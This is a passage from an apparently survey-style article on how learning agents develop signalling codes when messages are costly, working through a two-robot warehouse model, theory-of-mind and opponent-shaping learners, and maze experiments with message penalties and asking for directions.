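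Delaying the cost also helps. Suppose communication is free for the first twenty updates and costs each robot 0.20 after that. D and E are about 0.20 when the cost begins. Sending and listening still decline, but only to about 0.64, and then they recover. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes a similar training set-up, in which two agents incur a small cost for every message other than silence, and the cost rises during training. A separate penalty discourages the agents from never speaking.

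#### Would it help if the robots shared their rewards?

Economists have a related explanation for why people put too little effort into communication. In *Modes of Communication*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2005) treat communication as moral hazard in teams, in which the sender and the receiver each choose how much effort to make and the result depends on both. A team member bears the full cost of its own effort but shares the benefit with the others, so it makes less effort than would be best for the team.

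The robots' payoffs have this feature. A successful message gives +1 to each of them, but the speaker counts only its own +1 when it decides whether to send. If each robot added its partner's payoff to its own, the benefit of a message would double, and so would the speed at which D and E grow. The pair could then bear a cost of about 0.31 each instead of 0.154. (The extra 2 in the paper's printed formulas has the same effect.)

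That is an improvement, but 0.31 is still far below 1. Selfishness therefore accounts for only part of the problem. Two robots that care fully about each other's rewards can still stop sending messages, because their early messages are worth too little even when the benefits to both robots are counted.

### When the robots start with opposite leanings

The runs in the table began with D and E both positive. If the starting probabilities are random, D and E have opposite signs half the time. For example, the speaker might lean towards red for north while the listener leans towards driving south after red. DE is then negative, so a message makes a correct drive slightly less likely than a random guess would, which gives the robots a reason to communicate less in addition to the cost.

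As in the free case, the weaker leaning reverses. The sum and the difference of D and E show how much this sets the robots back:

- D + E grows at the rate 2ab(D + E)
- D − E shrinks at the rate 2ab(D − E)

The difference between D and E fades, and their sum develops into the code. With D = 0.10 and E = −0.04, as in the first section, the sum is 0.06, and the pair learns much as if it had started at D = E = 0.03. This slows the pair down, and the highest cost at which it can still develop a code is about 0.11. If E had been +0.04, the sum would have been 0.14 and the limit about 0.16.

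If the leanings are equal and opposite, such as 1/15 and −1/15, the sum is zero. D and E both shrink towards zero, and any positive cost leads the robots to stop communicating unless a chance event breaks the tie first.

D = E = 1/15 is therefore a fairly lucky start. With random draws between 0.4 and 0.6, only about a quarter of pairs have a D + E at least 2/15 from zero. Different pairs fail at different costs, so the success rate should fall gradually as the cost rises, and it does in the 2006 simulations when neither agent models the other.

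### Why the robots don't start again

Once the robots are silent, a = b = 0. If only the speaker starts sending, raising a above 0, it earns −a × cA. If only the listener starts watching, raising b above 0, it earns −b × cB. Silence is therefore a strict equilibrium in the choices to send and to listen when both costs are positive.

The silent equilibrium isn't strict in every part of the robots' rules. A silent speaker can change which colour it would flash for north, and a listener that never watches can change how it would respond to red, without affecting any payoff. So there are many silent equilibria, with different values of D and E, including some in which the robots have a perfect code but don't use it.

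Robots that have stopped communicating may not start again, even if they know the code perfectly. Since DE can't exceed 1, the benefit of sending a message can't exceed b. If b is below cA, the speaker sends less and a falls. If a is below cB, the listener watches less and b falls. When both conditions hold, a and b keep falling, so the pair always returns to silence. At a cost of 0.20 each, two robots that know the code perfectly but use it in fewer than 20 per cent of rounds will stop using it.

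The tipping point for a perfect code is a = cB and b = cA, where neither robot gains or loses by communicating more. To get past it from silence, both robots have to become more active together, and they lose out until they reach it. This is a joint exploration problem again, but the robots now have to coordinate on using the channel as well as on what the signals mean.

The theorem of Sahitaj and colleagues on strict equilibria doesn't cover silence, because silence uses no signal. But the rates of change in this model show that silence attracts nearby learners.

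It matters how the cost grows with the amount of communication. In the 2006 model, watching twice as often costs twice as much, so the first few looks cost as much as any others. In *Communication and Influence*, agents choose how intensively to talk and how intensively to listen, and the two choices together determine how precise the communication is. The cost of each rises more and more steeply with intensity, so low levels of communication can cost very little.

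For example, suppose the speaker's cost is ½ × c × a² instead of c × a, and the listener's cost is ½ × c × b². The rate of change of a becomes bDE − c × a. If a and b are equal and small, this rate is positive whenever DE is greater than c. Two robots that already have a good code could then return to using it in small joint steps. Robots with no code would still move towards silence, because DE is only 0.004 when D = E = 1/15.

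### Who pays?

The table shows what happens when different robots bear the cost. The last column gives the highest cost at which the pair in the worked example still develops a shared code.

| Who pays | Who loses by leaving silence alone? | What remains if communication fails | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | neither robot | it doesn't fail from this start | no limit |
| Speaker only | the speaker | a dark lamp, which the listener may still watch | between 0.25 and 0.26 |
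| Listener only | the listener | a flashing lamp that nobody watches | between 0.25 and 0.26 |
| Both | both robots | a dark lamp that nobody watches | about 0.154 each |

The two middle limits are equal because the speaker and the listener have symmetric roles in the formulas. Their roles might not be symmetric in a real task, for instance if one of them learns faster.

#### A given total is easier to bear if both pay

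The robots can reach a code at a total cost of up to about 0.31 when they share it, compared with about 0.26 when it all falls on one of them. At a total of 0.28, they succeed if each robot has a cost of 0.14 and fail if one has the full cost. The code improves at a speed that depends on a × b, which, for a given sum of a and b, is largest when they are equal. If one robot has the whole cost, it stops communicating while the other still communicates in most rounds, and the other's activity is wasted.

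Splitting the cost evenly also has a disadvantage. If communication fails, both robots have to change their behavior to restart it. If only one robot bears the cost, the other can still experiment without a penalty.

#### A listener that costs nothing

Suppose only the speaker bears a cost, and it is 0.26, just above the limit. The speaker goes silent, but the listener still watches in about 83 per cent of rounds and has reached E = 0.52. If the speaker switched directly to perfectly clear signals, each message would bring it 0.83 × 0.52 = 0.43, well above the cost. The robots' final state is therefore not an equilibrium, because the speaker could do much better by changing only its own behaviour.

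A policy-gradient speaker doesn't find this improvement because it takes only small steps. With its current signals, where D is also 0.52, a message gains about 0.22, so the speaker has no incentive to send one. While it sends nothing, it also has no incentive to make its signals clearer. A speaker that occasionally tried a completely different rule could find the improvement.

When the cost was 0.20 for both robots, neither could have saved the code by suddenly becoming perfect. A perfectly clear speaker could have gained at most b × E per message, which never rose above 0.10 at any stage of the run, and the listener faced the same limit.

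Agents can get stuck in a similar way when the speaker chooses between a free signal and a costly one. *Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals* (Jäger, 2008) considers a game with two states, which occur 75 and 25 per cent of the time. One signal is free and the other costs 0.1. The better of the two codes uses the costly signal for the rare state and earns 0.975 on average. But a population can also settle into a pattern where speakers use only the free signal and listeners always guess the common state, which earns an average of 0.75.

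The expensive signal is worth sending only if listeners respond to it with the rare state more than 10 per cent of the time. While nobody sends it, listeners lose nothing by changing how they would respond. If their responses drift past 10 per cent, speakers gain by using the signal, and the population can leave the trap. Similar drift can help the robots start communicating when only the speaker bears a cost, provided that the listener's costless experiments raise b × |E| above cA and the speaker discovers this.

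#### A cost the listener can't avoid

In Jäger's game, the listener always observes the signal. Jäger shows that any cost the signal imposes on the listener therefore doesn't affect the equilibria or how the population evolves. The listener bears the same cost whatever it does next, so the cost can't change which response is best. In the 2006 model, the listener's cost matters because the listener can avoid it by looking away.

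The option of looking away endangers communication between the robots because communicating has a cost. When communication has no cost, the option is harmless or even useful. Hurkens and Schlag (2003), in *Evolutionary insights on the willingness to communicate*, studied populations whose members could exchange cheap talk before playing a game. When the game rewarded players for choosing the same action, evolution guaranteed an efficient outcome only if players could decline to take part in the talk.

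### Does the escape time grow exponentially with the cost?

Lőrincz and colleagues make a stronger claim about the early stage. They argue that while the signals mean almost nothing, D and E change mainly by chance, in a random walk, and communication becomes beneficial only when the walk passes some threshold. They add that a higher cost raises the threshold, and that the time needed to pass it "grows exponentially". Neither the 2006 version nor the published 2007 version contains a proof of this claim, and it appears to be wrong for a random walk.

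Sending a message gives the speaker a net benefit when bDE is greater than cA. If b and D stay fixed, E must exceed cA ÷ (bD), so doubling the cost doubles the distance E has to move. A random walk with no preferred direction takes time proportional to the square of the distance. With steps of 0.01, it needs about 100 steps to get 0.1 away from its starting point and about 400 to get 0.2 away. Doubling the cost therefore makes the wait four times as long. This quadratic growth is much slower than exponential growth once the cost is large compared with the steps.

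An exponential waiting time usually means that something keeps pulling the walk back. *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) derives the standard Arrhenius–Kramers law for a particle that stays in a dip until weak noise pushes it out. The average escape time is proportional to exp(height of the barrier ÷ strength of the noise). But D and E aren't in a dip, because when they have the same sign, their rates of change push them away from zero. They should then pass the threshold sooner than an undirected walk would.

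A higher cost shortens the time available. If messages bring almost no benefit, a and b reach zero after a time proportional to 1 ÷ cost. Doubling the cost therefore doubles the distance a random walk must cover and halves the time available. When success is already unlikely, the chance that a walk gets far enough in time falls roughly as exp(−k × distance² ÷ time), where k is a constant, so doubling the cost multiplies the exponent by eight. The chance of success can thus fall exponentially or even faster as the cost rises, although the time needed does not grow exponentially. This may be the sound idea behind the claim.

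The exponential claim would hold at a later stage, when the robots are already silent. Suppose they have a code with fixed D and E of the same sign, and both have the same cost c. To start communicating again, they have to raise a and b together to c ÷ (DE), and the cost pushes both values back until they get there. The height of this barrier is c² ÷ (DE), so by the Arrhenius–Kramers law, doubling the cost would quadruple the exponent.

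Even this assumes the robots keep experimenting. A speaker that never sends gets no new evidence about sending, and a listener that never watches gets none about watching. If the robots stop experimenting completely when a and b reach zero, they will stay silent however long they run.

The published version adds a different reason to expect steep failure. Lőrincz and colleagues argue that the success rate should fall much more sharply with cost when there are more meanings to agree on. In their example, two agents must settle who does which of two tasks, at which of three times and with which of two tools, which makes 24 possibilities. The number of meanings grows exponentially with the number of choices, so this argument has a firmer basis than the one about random walks. But it is still a prediction, because their simulations had only two states and two signals.

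## Does it help if an agent can model its partner?

Two robots with lamps that are costly to flash stop signaling because each judges a flash by how its partner responds now, when the signals mean almost nothing. A robot that could predict how its partner would respond to clearer signals would have a reason to keep signaling. Lőrincz and colleagues tested this in 2006 by running the two-state model with learners that knew different things about each other.

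They averaged 1,000 runs of at most 1,000 deliveries each, using the starting values described earlier. A run counted as a success once the robots made 100 correct drives in a row.

| Speaker | Listener | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit policy gradient | Explicit policy gradient | Falls as the cost rises |
| General policy gradient | General policy gradient | Also falls, but is higher |
| 1-step model | Policy gradient | High |
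| 1-step model | 1-step model | High |
| 2-step model | 1-step model | High |
| 2-step model | 2-step model | About 50% |

The explicit method puts estimates of the partner's probabilities into the payoff formula and follows the formula's slope. The general method uses only the rewards the agent receives. Lőrincz and colleagues think the general method does better because individual rewards carry some information about the partner's aims. But their pseudo-code gives a step size of 0.05 for the explicit method and none for the general one, so the general learners may simply have learned faster.

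Most of the results appear only as plots, and the 50 per cent success rate is one of the few given in the text. The plot of learning times leaves out failed runs, which makes the pair of 2-step agents look very fast.

### Leaders and followers

A 1-step agent works out its best response assuming its partner will keep behaving as it has so far. A 2-step agent assumes its partner is a 1-step agent, so it works out what would be best if the partner adapted to it. In the pseudo-code, the 1-step agent therefore follows its partner's leaning, while the 2-step agent exaggerates its own.

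Suppose the robots have made ten deliveries, five to each door, and the listener watched every flash. The speaker flashed red for three of the north deliveries and two of the south ones, so it leans slightly towards "red means north". The listener drove north after one of the five red flashes and four of the five blue ones, so it leans towards "red means south". The table shows what each pairing does next.

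| Speaker | Listener | Speaker flashes red for | After red, listener drives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-step | 1-step | north | north | always right |
| 1-step | 2-step | south | south | always right |
| 2-step | 2-step | north | south | always wrong |
| 1-step | 1-step | south | north | wrong at first |

A leader and a follower agree at once because both use the same record. The 2-step speaker looks at how it has used red so far, and the 1-step listener looks at the same flashes. Ten deliveries are far too few to reveal the speaker's true probabilities, but a chance imbalance in how it used red works just as well. In the simulations, a 2-step agent with a 1-step partner needed about ten rounds of observation and then a single step to agree.

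Two leaders each keep their own code and wait for the other to adapt. They succeed only if their initial leanings match, which happens half the time because the starting probabilities are drawn independently at random. Otherwise, the speaker signals perfectly and the listener responds with perfect consistency, but every drive goes to the wrong door. At a cost of 0.20 each, both robots score −1.20 per delivery, which is worse than if they had stayed silent. Nothing in the rule makes them stop, because a 2-step agent checks only how often the two communicate, and each new round makes its own leaning look stronger.

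Two followers could have the opposite problem and keep swapping codes. They can avoid this because each relies on a running record, and the two records usually differ in strength. In the example, the listener's evidence about the speaker is weak (three against two), while the speaker's evidence about the listener is strong (one against four). About three more deliveries are enough to reverse the listener's view, and it switches to "red means south", the code the speaker has already adopted.

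Lőrincz and colleagues point out that two leaders could notice their mistake. Agreement comes very quickly if it comes at all, so a delay is evidence that the partner isn't a follower. After every failure, each robot could then toss a coin to decide whether to keep its code or switch to its partner's. The robots agree when exactly one of them switches, which happens half the time, so they would need two attempts on average.

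### How much of the success comes from the model?

The 1-step rule includes a test of whether to communicate, and the test favors communicating. The speaker stays silent only if 2b is less than the cost of communicating, where b is how often the listener watches. Under the paper's payoff formula, with its extra 2, 2b is what a message would be worth if the robots already had a perfect code. Since b starts at 0.75, 2b starts at 1.5, which is more than any cost the model allows.

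A speaker that really chose the best response to its partner's current behaviour would be much more cautious. With E = 1/15 and b = 0.75, even a perfectly clear message gains it only 0.05, so it would go silent at any higher cost. The policy-gradient pair in the worked example could cope with costs of up to 0.154. Accurately modelling the listener's current behaviour therefore makes the problem worse, and the rule works because it overestimates the channel's value.

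For example, when a 1-step speaker is paired with a policy-gradient listener at a cost of 0.50 each, the speaker sends every time and makes its signals perfectly clear, so D is 1 from the start. The listener watches less at first, but b falls only from 0.75 to 0.67 before recovering, and E reaches 1 by the fourteenth update. The speaker had to send messages that cost ten times what they were worth to reach this outcome.

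The 1-step rule uses the partner's past behaviour and the agent's own cost. It does not use the partner's rewards, although Lőrincz and colleagues call access to those rewards the decisive factor. The explicit policy-gradient learners estimated the same behaviour but did badly. Unlike the 1-step agents, they updated their policies in small steps and valued messages at their current worth.

The partner's payoff matters to a 2-step speaker. The speaker can reason that if it always sends clear signals, the listener will earn 1 − cB by watching and following them, more than the zero it gets from silence. The listener should therefore learn to follow, and each message will then earn the speaker 1 − cA. This argument holds at any cost below 1 without overrating anything, but it requires a listener that adapts and a speaker that knows the listener's cost is low enough to make following worthwhile.

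### Is a partner model necessary?

The title of Lőrincz and colleagues' 2006 paper says that a mind model "seems necessary", and they conclude that "emotional intelligence", the ability to sense and model a partner's rewards, is necessary. Their results support a weaker claim, because policy-gradient pairs without this ability often succeed when the cost is low. The paper also lists exceptions at higher costs, such as when one partner isn't learning. The difficulty arises mainly when both agents learn at about the same speed.

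Agents can also succeed without modeling each other if they receive the same reward. Lőrincz and colleagues tried this with SARSA, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action leads to. The agents reached agreement, though very slowly. In the earlier calculation, sharing rewards only doubled the communication cost that policy-gradient robots could tolerate, so the way SARSA explores may also have contributed to its success.

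*Learning to Communicate Implicitly By Actions* (2018) makes a similar claim, that agents can develop communication through their actions only if they can reason about each other's minds or have direct access to them through centralised training. The second option already weakens the case that a partner model is necessary. The evidence against necessity is stronger when messages are free. Urn learners, which have no model of their partners, find a two-state code with probability 1, and *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) reports that standard learning algorithms can produce communication even between agents whose interests partly conflict. A partner model is one remedy for the start-up problem, and in the simulations it can work very quickly.

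### Thinking further ahead than the partner expects

The clash between two leaders also occurs in richer games. *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, studies how pairs set up a code from nothing. Each agent has a token on a three-by-three board, but only the speaker knows where both tokens should end up. The speaker moves first and can tell the listener where to go only through the path of its own token.

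The agents differed in how deeply they reasoned. At depth 0, an agent learns only from what happened after each message. At depth 1, it can also imagine its partner as a depth-0 agent, and at depth 2, as a depth-1 agent. An agent can fall back on shallower reasoning if its predictions fail. The table gives the average number of failed rounds before a pair succeeded with all 56 arrangements of the tokens.

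| | Listener at depth 0 | Listener at depth 1 | Listener at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speaker at depth 0** | 771 | 49 | 290 |
| **Speaker at depth 1** | 221 | 139 | 108 |
| **Speaker at depth 2** | 258 | 52 | 144 |

Two depth-0 agents do worse than chance because they draw opposite lessons from a failure. In the warehouse example, suppose the speaker flashes red for north and the listener drives south. The speaker concludes that red makes the listener drive south, while the listener concludes that red can't mean south. For the next south delivery, the speaker flashes red and the listener drives north.

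A depth-1 listener avoids this by considering the failure from the speaker's side. It infers that the speaker now expects red to send it south, so it adopts that meaning, even though it still doesn't know what the speaker originally meant. With a model in the listener alone, the number of failures falls from 771 to 49. It falls less when both agents have a model, to 139, or when only the speaker has one, to 221.

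Messages in this game carried no penalty. If each failed round included one penalized message, the depth-0 pair would be penalized for 771 useless messages. If agents could also give up, that pair would have many more chances to do so than the best pair.

The speakers in that table preferred short messages. When de Weerd and colleagues gave them a preference for short paths that cross the listener's target, a depth-1 listener with a depth-0 speaker failed only seven times on average, and a depth-2 speaker with a depth-1 listener never failed. The preference did not help two depth-0 agents, who still failed 776 times, because neither considers why its partner chose a path. The more successful pairs started with an advantage, however, because the listener simulated the speaker using the same preference.

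The same mismatch also occurs between language models. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two language-model agents repeatedly chose between A and B without exchanging messages. Each scored 5 when they chose differently and nothing when they chose the same. When the agents could see only the previous round, every pair whose reasoning depths were one level apart scored the maximum of 75, and every other pair scored 0. Two 1-step robots usually succeed, but two depth-1 language-model agents failed because they were in identical positions, and neither had a weaker record that would make it give way first.

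Mu and colleagues then built an agent that models partners of depths 0, 1 and 2, tracks which model has best predicted the real partner, and responds to what that model predicts next. It coordinated reliably with different kinds of partner. Lőrincz and colleagues had suggested something similar for their two leaders. But this game has no private information or signals, so it tests how agents settle who leads, not whether they could invent a code.

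### Speakers that imagine a listener

A speaker can also model an ideal listener, which requires no information about its actual partner. Bhatt and Buro (2021), in *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, built a speaker that calculates which message would make the true state look most likely to a listener who knew the speaker's habits, then sends that message.

If the speaker flashes red for 55 per cent of north deliveries and 45 per cent of south ones, such a listener would put the chance of north at 0.55 after red and 0.45 after blue. The speaker therefore flashes red for every north delivery and blue for every south one. D rises from 0.10 to 1, as it does for a 2-step speaker, and an ordinary learning listener can then learn the code.

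The method should also help when one door is busier. Under this rule, the earlier speaker whose blue flashes fell short of the four-to-one threshold would use blue only for south and meet that threshold immediately. The rule also gives an unused message the highest possible score, so a speaker using one colour for two doors will try the unused colour, which is what a pair stuck in partial pooling needs.

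Bhatt and Buro tested a speaker that models an imagined listener on 1,000 random payoff tables with three states and 1,000 with 32. The agents reached the best policy in nearly all runs, while independent learners often learned a worse one. In the climbing game, a standard three-state test, the agents reached the best policy in around 300 rounds. There, the imagined listener led to the best actions more often than a speaker that, much like a 1-step speaker, modelled the listener's actual behaviour. Sending messages carried no penalty and both agents received the same reward, so the speaker never had to decide whether a message was worth sending.

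In *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents*, Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2020) let learners treat a message as a deliberate choice that reveals something about its sender. The agents learned to infer more from a message than its literal content, and their protocols did better than ones developed without this reasoning.

In the obverter method, an agent uses itself as a model of the listener and sends the message it would understand best. *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning From Raw Visual Input* (Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas, 2018) applied this method to pairs of neural networks that took turns as speaker and listener. The speaker saw a picture of one of 40 kinds of object, such as a red sphere, and sent a string of up to 20 symbols. The listener saw another picture and decided whether it showed the same kind of object. Each agent used one network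 for both speaking and listening, and only the listener learned in each round. An agent therefore can't develop a way of speaking that conflicts with how it listens, which removes one source of mismatch.

A listener that always answered "different" would have been right 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy reached 93 per cent after about 7,000 rounds, when the two agents could understand each other even though their messages for the same object had no overlap. By round 16,760, accuracy was 98 per cent and the agents mostly used the same messages, typically with one part for the shape and another for the colour. In a separate test on five kinds of object that the agents had not seen in training, accuracy ranged from 80 to 100 per cent.

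The listener had an easier task than the warehouse robots because it was told the right answer after every round, and messages were free. *Developmentally motivated emergence of compositional communication via template transfer* (2019) states that the method also requires agents to have identical architectures and be able to exchange roles. A robot that can see the doors but can't drive has no experience of listening to draw on. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) still relies on the same idea, in a population whose members can exchange roles. They develop words from scratch using the same learned parameters to speak and to listen, and a listener that picks the wrong object finds out which one was right.

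### Shaping how the partner learns

Opponent-shaping methods model the partner's learning. An agent using the best-known one, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), predicts its partner's next learning step and accounts for how changing its own policy would alter that step. Researchers have mostly used LOLA where interests conflict, but it could also apply to the robots.

An ordinary policy-gradient speaker has no reason to change if the listener ignores the lamp. A LOLA speaker also considers that clearer signals would make the listener learn faster. Leaving out a much smaller term, D then changes at the rate

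2ab(E + kD), where k = 2ab × h

and h is the size of the listener's predicted step. The term kD strengthens whatever leaning the speaker already has, even when E is zero. LOLA thus turns the speaker into a gradual version of the 2-step leader.

This foresight adds little to a message's value compared with its cost. In the worked example, with D and E at 1/15, an ordinary speaker values a message at 0.0033. Looking ahead with h = 1, twenty times the robots' actual step size, raises that to only 0.0071, far below a cost of 0.10. The 2-step speaker keeps sending because it predicts where the listener will end up, whereas one step of learning takes the listener only a small part of the way there.

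Two LOLA robots can also interfere with each other. If their leanings are equal and opposite, they fade when k is below 1 and grow when k is above 1. At the starting values of a and b, k passes 1 when h is about 0.89. Beyond that, each robot strengthens its own code, expecting the other to give way.

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) illustrates the same failure with a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite ways. Each LOLA rider pedals harder to make the other yield, and both end up worse off. The paper's alternative, SOS, avoids this. *COLA* (2022) looks for learning rules that stay consistent when both agents use them. However, it assumes that each agent has access to the other's payoffs, parameters and gradients, which is more than the 2-step robots had access to.

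When interests conflict, leading can be a way to exploit a partner. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that a language-model agent trained to shape its opponent's learning consistently outscored that opponent in repeated matrix games, in one case by 2.98 to 1.01 per round. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) shows that in the tandem game, two SOS learners do better than two LOLA learners, but a LOLA learner does even better against an SOS learner. Choosing a learning method therefore becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which each side has an incentive to pick LOLA. The warehouse robots don't have this incentive, because "red means north" and "red means south" are worth the same to both of them, so the follower loses nothing by adopting the leader's code.

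## What happens when reinforcement learning agents pay for messages in larger tasks?

The two robots with a lamp find out after every delivery whether a flash helped. In larger tasks, an agent may send dozens of messages before it learns whether it succeeded, and must work out from that one result which messages were useful. Researchers have penalized neural-network agents for sending messages in mazes, guessing games and rescue missions. Agents that learned only from rewards often failed to learn to communicate if each message reduced their reward from the first episode. They did better if messages used up time instead, or if the penalty started later. Agents with another source of information about their messages often learned to communicate despite an early penalty.

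### Four ways to pay in a maze

In *Over-communicate no more*, Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues trained pairs of agents to reach a target in a small maze. The speaker sees the whole maze but can't move. The listener moves, but it sees either nothing or only the three squares in front of it. The target is in one of four corners, nine steps and two junctions from the start. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the listener gets there within 100 steps. At each step, the speaker picks one of five symbols, including a null symbol that counts as silence. The two networks share no weights and pass no learning signals to each other, so each learns only from rewards.

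Kalinowska and colleagues compared four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What a message costs | Pairs that solved the maze | Amount of talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free messages | nothing | all | a message at every step |
| Fixed penalty | the speaker pays 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 from the start | few did so reliably | very little early in training |
| Staged penalty | nothing at first, then a rising fee for the speaker | about as many as with free messages | slightly less than with free messages |
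| Asking | the listener gives up a move | about as many as with free messages | the least |

The researchers trained ten pairs of agents with different random seeds for every combination of learning rate and network size, then reported the combination with the best average. The fixed penalty did badly even with the best of these settings.

When messages were free, speakers kept talking in corridors where a listener with a view could see that there was only one way to go. If the listener had a memory, the best speakers announced the first turn in advance and repeated the message for four steps.

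A fixed penalty reduced the number of messages from the beginning of training. Kalinowska and colleagues suggest that this early silence left the agents with too few chances to try out a code, and a rough calculation supports them. A speaker that picked its symbols at random would send about 80 penalized messages in an episode that ran to the 100-step limit. At 0.05 each, the penalties would total 4, four times the most the speaker could earn. A pair with a working code needs at most nine messages, for a total penalty of 0.45. The total penalty is therefore largest when the agents have yet to understand each other, because the listener takes longer to finish. The two-state model doesn't include this effect because each delivery in it involves at most one message.

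At a penalty of 0.1, nine messages use up 0.9 of the reward, so a pair whose listener has neither a view nor a memory has little to gain from a code. At the two lower penalties, the speaker does clearly better with a code than by staying silent. A penalty of 0.05 seemed to work best, which is odd because the race in the two-state model would favour 0.01. With only ten pairs per setting, this result may be due to chance.

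#### Why staged penalties barely reduced talk

The staged penalties started at zero. One schedule then rose by 0.01 at a time, and a faster one went from 0.01 to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A pair moved to the next stage when its success rate passed a threshold of 92, 95 or 97 per cent, or after 15 million training steps if it never did. The slower schedule gave better results. These pairs learned to solve the maze, but once they had a working protocol, they hardly changed it as the penalty rose.

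This may be because sending fewer messages, like escaping from partial pooling, requires both agents to change. The null symbol carries no penalty, so the speaker could lose less reward by staying silent in corridors. But the listener would have to keep walking when it received the null symbol, and it has had little practice at this because the speaker has nearly always sent something. If only the speaker changes, the listener may stop or turn back, so the pair risks losing a reward of 1 to avoid a penalty of a few hundredths.

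#### Asking for directions

In the fourth arrangement, the listener receives a message only if it asks for one by standing still for a step. Listeners without a memory asked about 2.06 times per episode when they could see the squares in front of them. The optimum is 2, once at each junction. Listeners that could see nothing asked about 9.76 times. Their optimum is 9 because they need an instruction for every move.

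Asking also worked in two other mazes, one with dead ends and one with four rooms and 32 possible targets. In these two mazes, Kalinowska and colleagues tested only listeners that had both a view and a memory. The pairs reliably reached the target with fewer messages than under any other arrangement, although they took slightly longer routes in some mazes.

### Why a lost move may do less harm than a fee

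The listener loses little by standing still before it knows where to go, because a move is worth little at that point. This is an inference from the rules of the task that Kalinowska and colleagues didn't test separately.

Each step of delay reduces the value of the final reward by 1 per cent, so a listener that stands still to ask a question loses about 1 per cent of the reward it expects. A listener that expects 0.05 because it rarely finds the target loses 0.0005 per question, while one that expects 0.92, roughly what a perfect nine-step route is worth at the start, loses about 0.009. The loss grows as the code improves, whereas a fixed penalty of 0.05 stays the same throughout training.

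This calculation leaves out the time limit. A listener with no code may still reach the target by chance, and each question leaves it one fewer move to do so. Asking is therefore a small disadvantage at the start.

It also shows that the costs compared in the maze weren't equal, since even for a trained pair, a lost move costs slightly less than the smallest fee. The two arrangements also differ in who decides whether to communicate. The speaker decides when there is a fee, and the listener decides when messages have to be requested. One could test how much the timing of the cost matters by charging the listener a flat 0.009 for every question from the start and seeing whether fewer pairs succeed.

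Asking led to the least talk, which is more surprising because the deduction from reward was small. This is probably because the listener can stop asking without any change by the speaker. The listener often walks without a message, so it learns what to do in a corridor from what it sees. Under a penalty for sending, the speaker would have to stop sending messages, which would work only if the listener had already learned how to respond to silence.

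An opportunity cost isn't always this mild. In Cope and McBurney's model, a speaker gives up a fixed reward by signalling. That reward is as large before the agents have a code as afterwards, so losing it works like a fee. The agents in the maze are protected because their alternative to communicating is worth little until they can communicate.

Agents also learn more easily when a message is useful immediately. In another test, messages were free, but the speaker had to send its whole message at the start of the episode, and the listener saw it again at every step. Pairs whose listener had no view of the maze failed to solve the task. When the listener had a view, even the best pairs with a one-symbol message took at least 12 steps instead of 9, because they typically agreed on a signal for the first turn but not for the second. Listeners with a memory also kept asking at the junctions,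 although a single answer at the start could have identified the target.

### A free channel that the agents have to find

In most experiments, the channel is available at every step. Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023), in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made it available only in a pair of connected phone booths. The speaker and the listener are in separate rooms, and only the speaker knows which of two exits the listener must take. Using the booths is free, but a message gets through only if both agents are standing in the connected ones. The speaker's room also contains two unconnected decoy booths.

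A listener earns 1 for choosing the correct exit and loses 0.5 for the wrong one, so guessing earns 0.25 on average. Lo and colleagues trained five standard methods, with four random seeds each. None of the speakers learned to reach the working booth within the 20 steps of an episode, and all five methods stayed at the average reward for guessing. Two of the methods used information about the full state of the maze during training, which is meant to help agents learn what actions led to a reward, but they did no better than the others.

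A channel that is hard to reach acts like an upfront cost, because both agents have to spend time getting there before either can benefit. If only the listener goes to its booth, it delays its guess for nothing. Rewards lose 1 per cent of their value per step, so waiting ten steps lowers the value of a guess by only about 0.02. But a listener that is still waiting when the episode ends loses the guess's full value of 0.25.

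The larger problem is that the agents rarely get to practise communicating. In the two-state model, the code improves in proportion to ab, the share of rounds in which both robots use the lamp. This share started at 0.56. If two agents are each in the right booth 5 per cent of the time and their visits are independent, ab is 0.0025, and a code develops 225 times more slowly. Meanwhile, the listener learns that it can earn 0.25 by going straight to an exit, which makes it even less likely to wait for a call.

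Lo and colleagues got agents to the booths by rewarding them for being where the speaker's actions could change what the listener observed (a later section discusses this kind of incentive), but this alone didn't produce a code. The agents did better than guessing only when training also passed information from the listener's errors back to the speaker. Finding the channel and finding a meaning were therefore separate obstacles, and removing either one left the other in place.

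A second maze had three working booths. One charged 0.4 per use, one was free and reliable, and one was free but sometimes lost messages. Every method learned to avoid the booth with the fee. This is weak evidence that fees prevent communication, because the agents had two free alternatives and avoiding the fee was the best choice. If the booth with the fee had been the only one, a perfect code would have raised the reward from 0.25 to 1, a gain larger than the fee. The experiment doesn't show whether learners would have found that code.

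### Paying by the symbol

Some researchers penalize the length of a message instead of the decision to send one. The speaker then has to send a message, but it can choose how long to make it.

Agents use long messages when length isn't penalized. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) gave a speaker one of 1,000 inputs, some far more common than others, and a listener had to identify the input from a string of symbols. Most messages were close to the maximum length, which was 30 symbols in the main comparison. Common words tend to be short in human languages, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation, but the networks used their longest messages for the most common inputs.

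Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the listener. Untrained speakers had no preference for long messages and produced symbols more or less at random. But an untrained listener can more easily tell a long message apart from others, and the speaker had no reason to save effort. When the researchers added a penalty for length, the speaker began to use shorter messages for common inputs.

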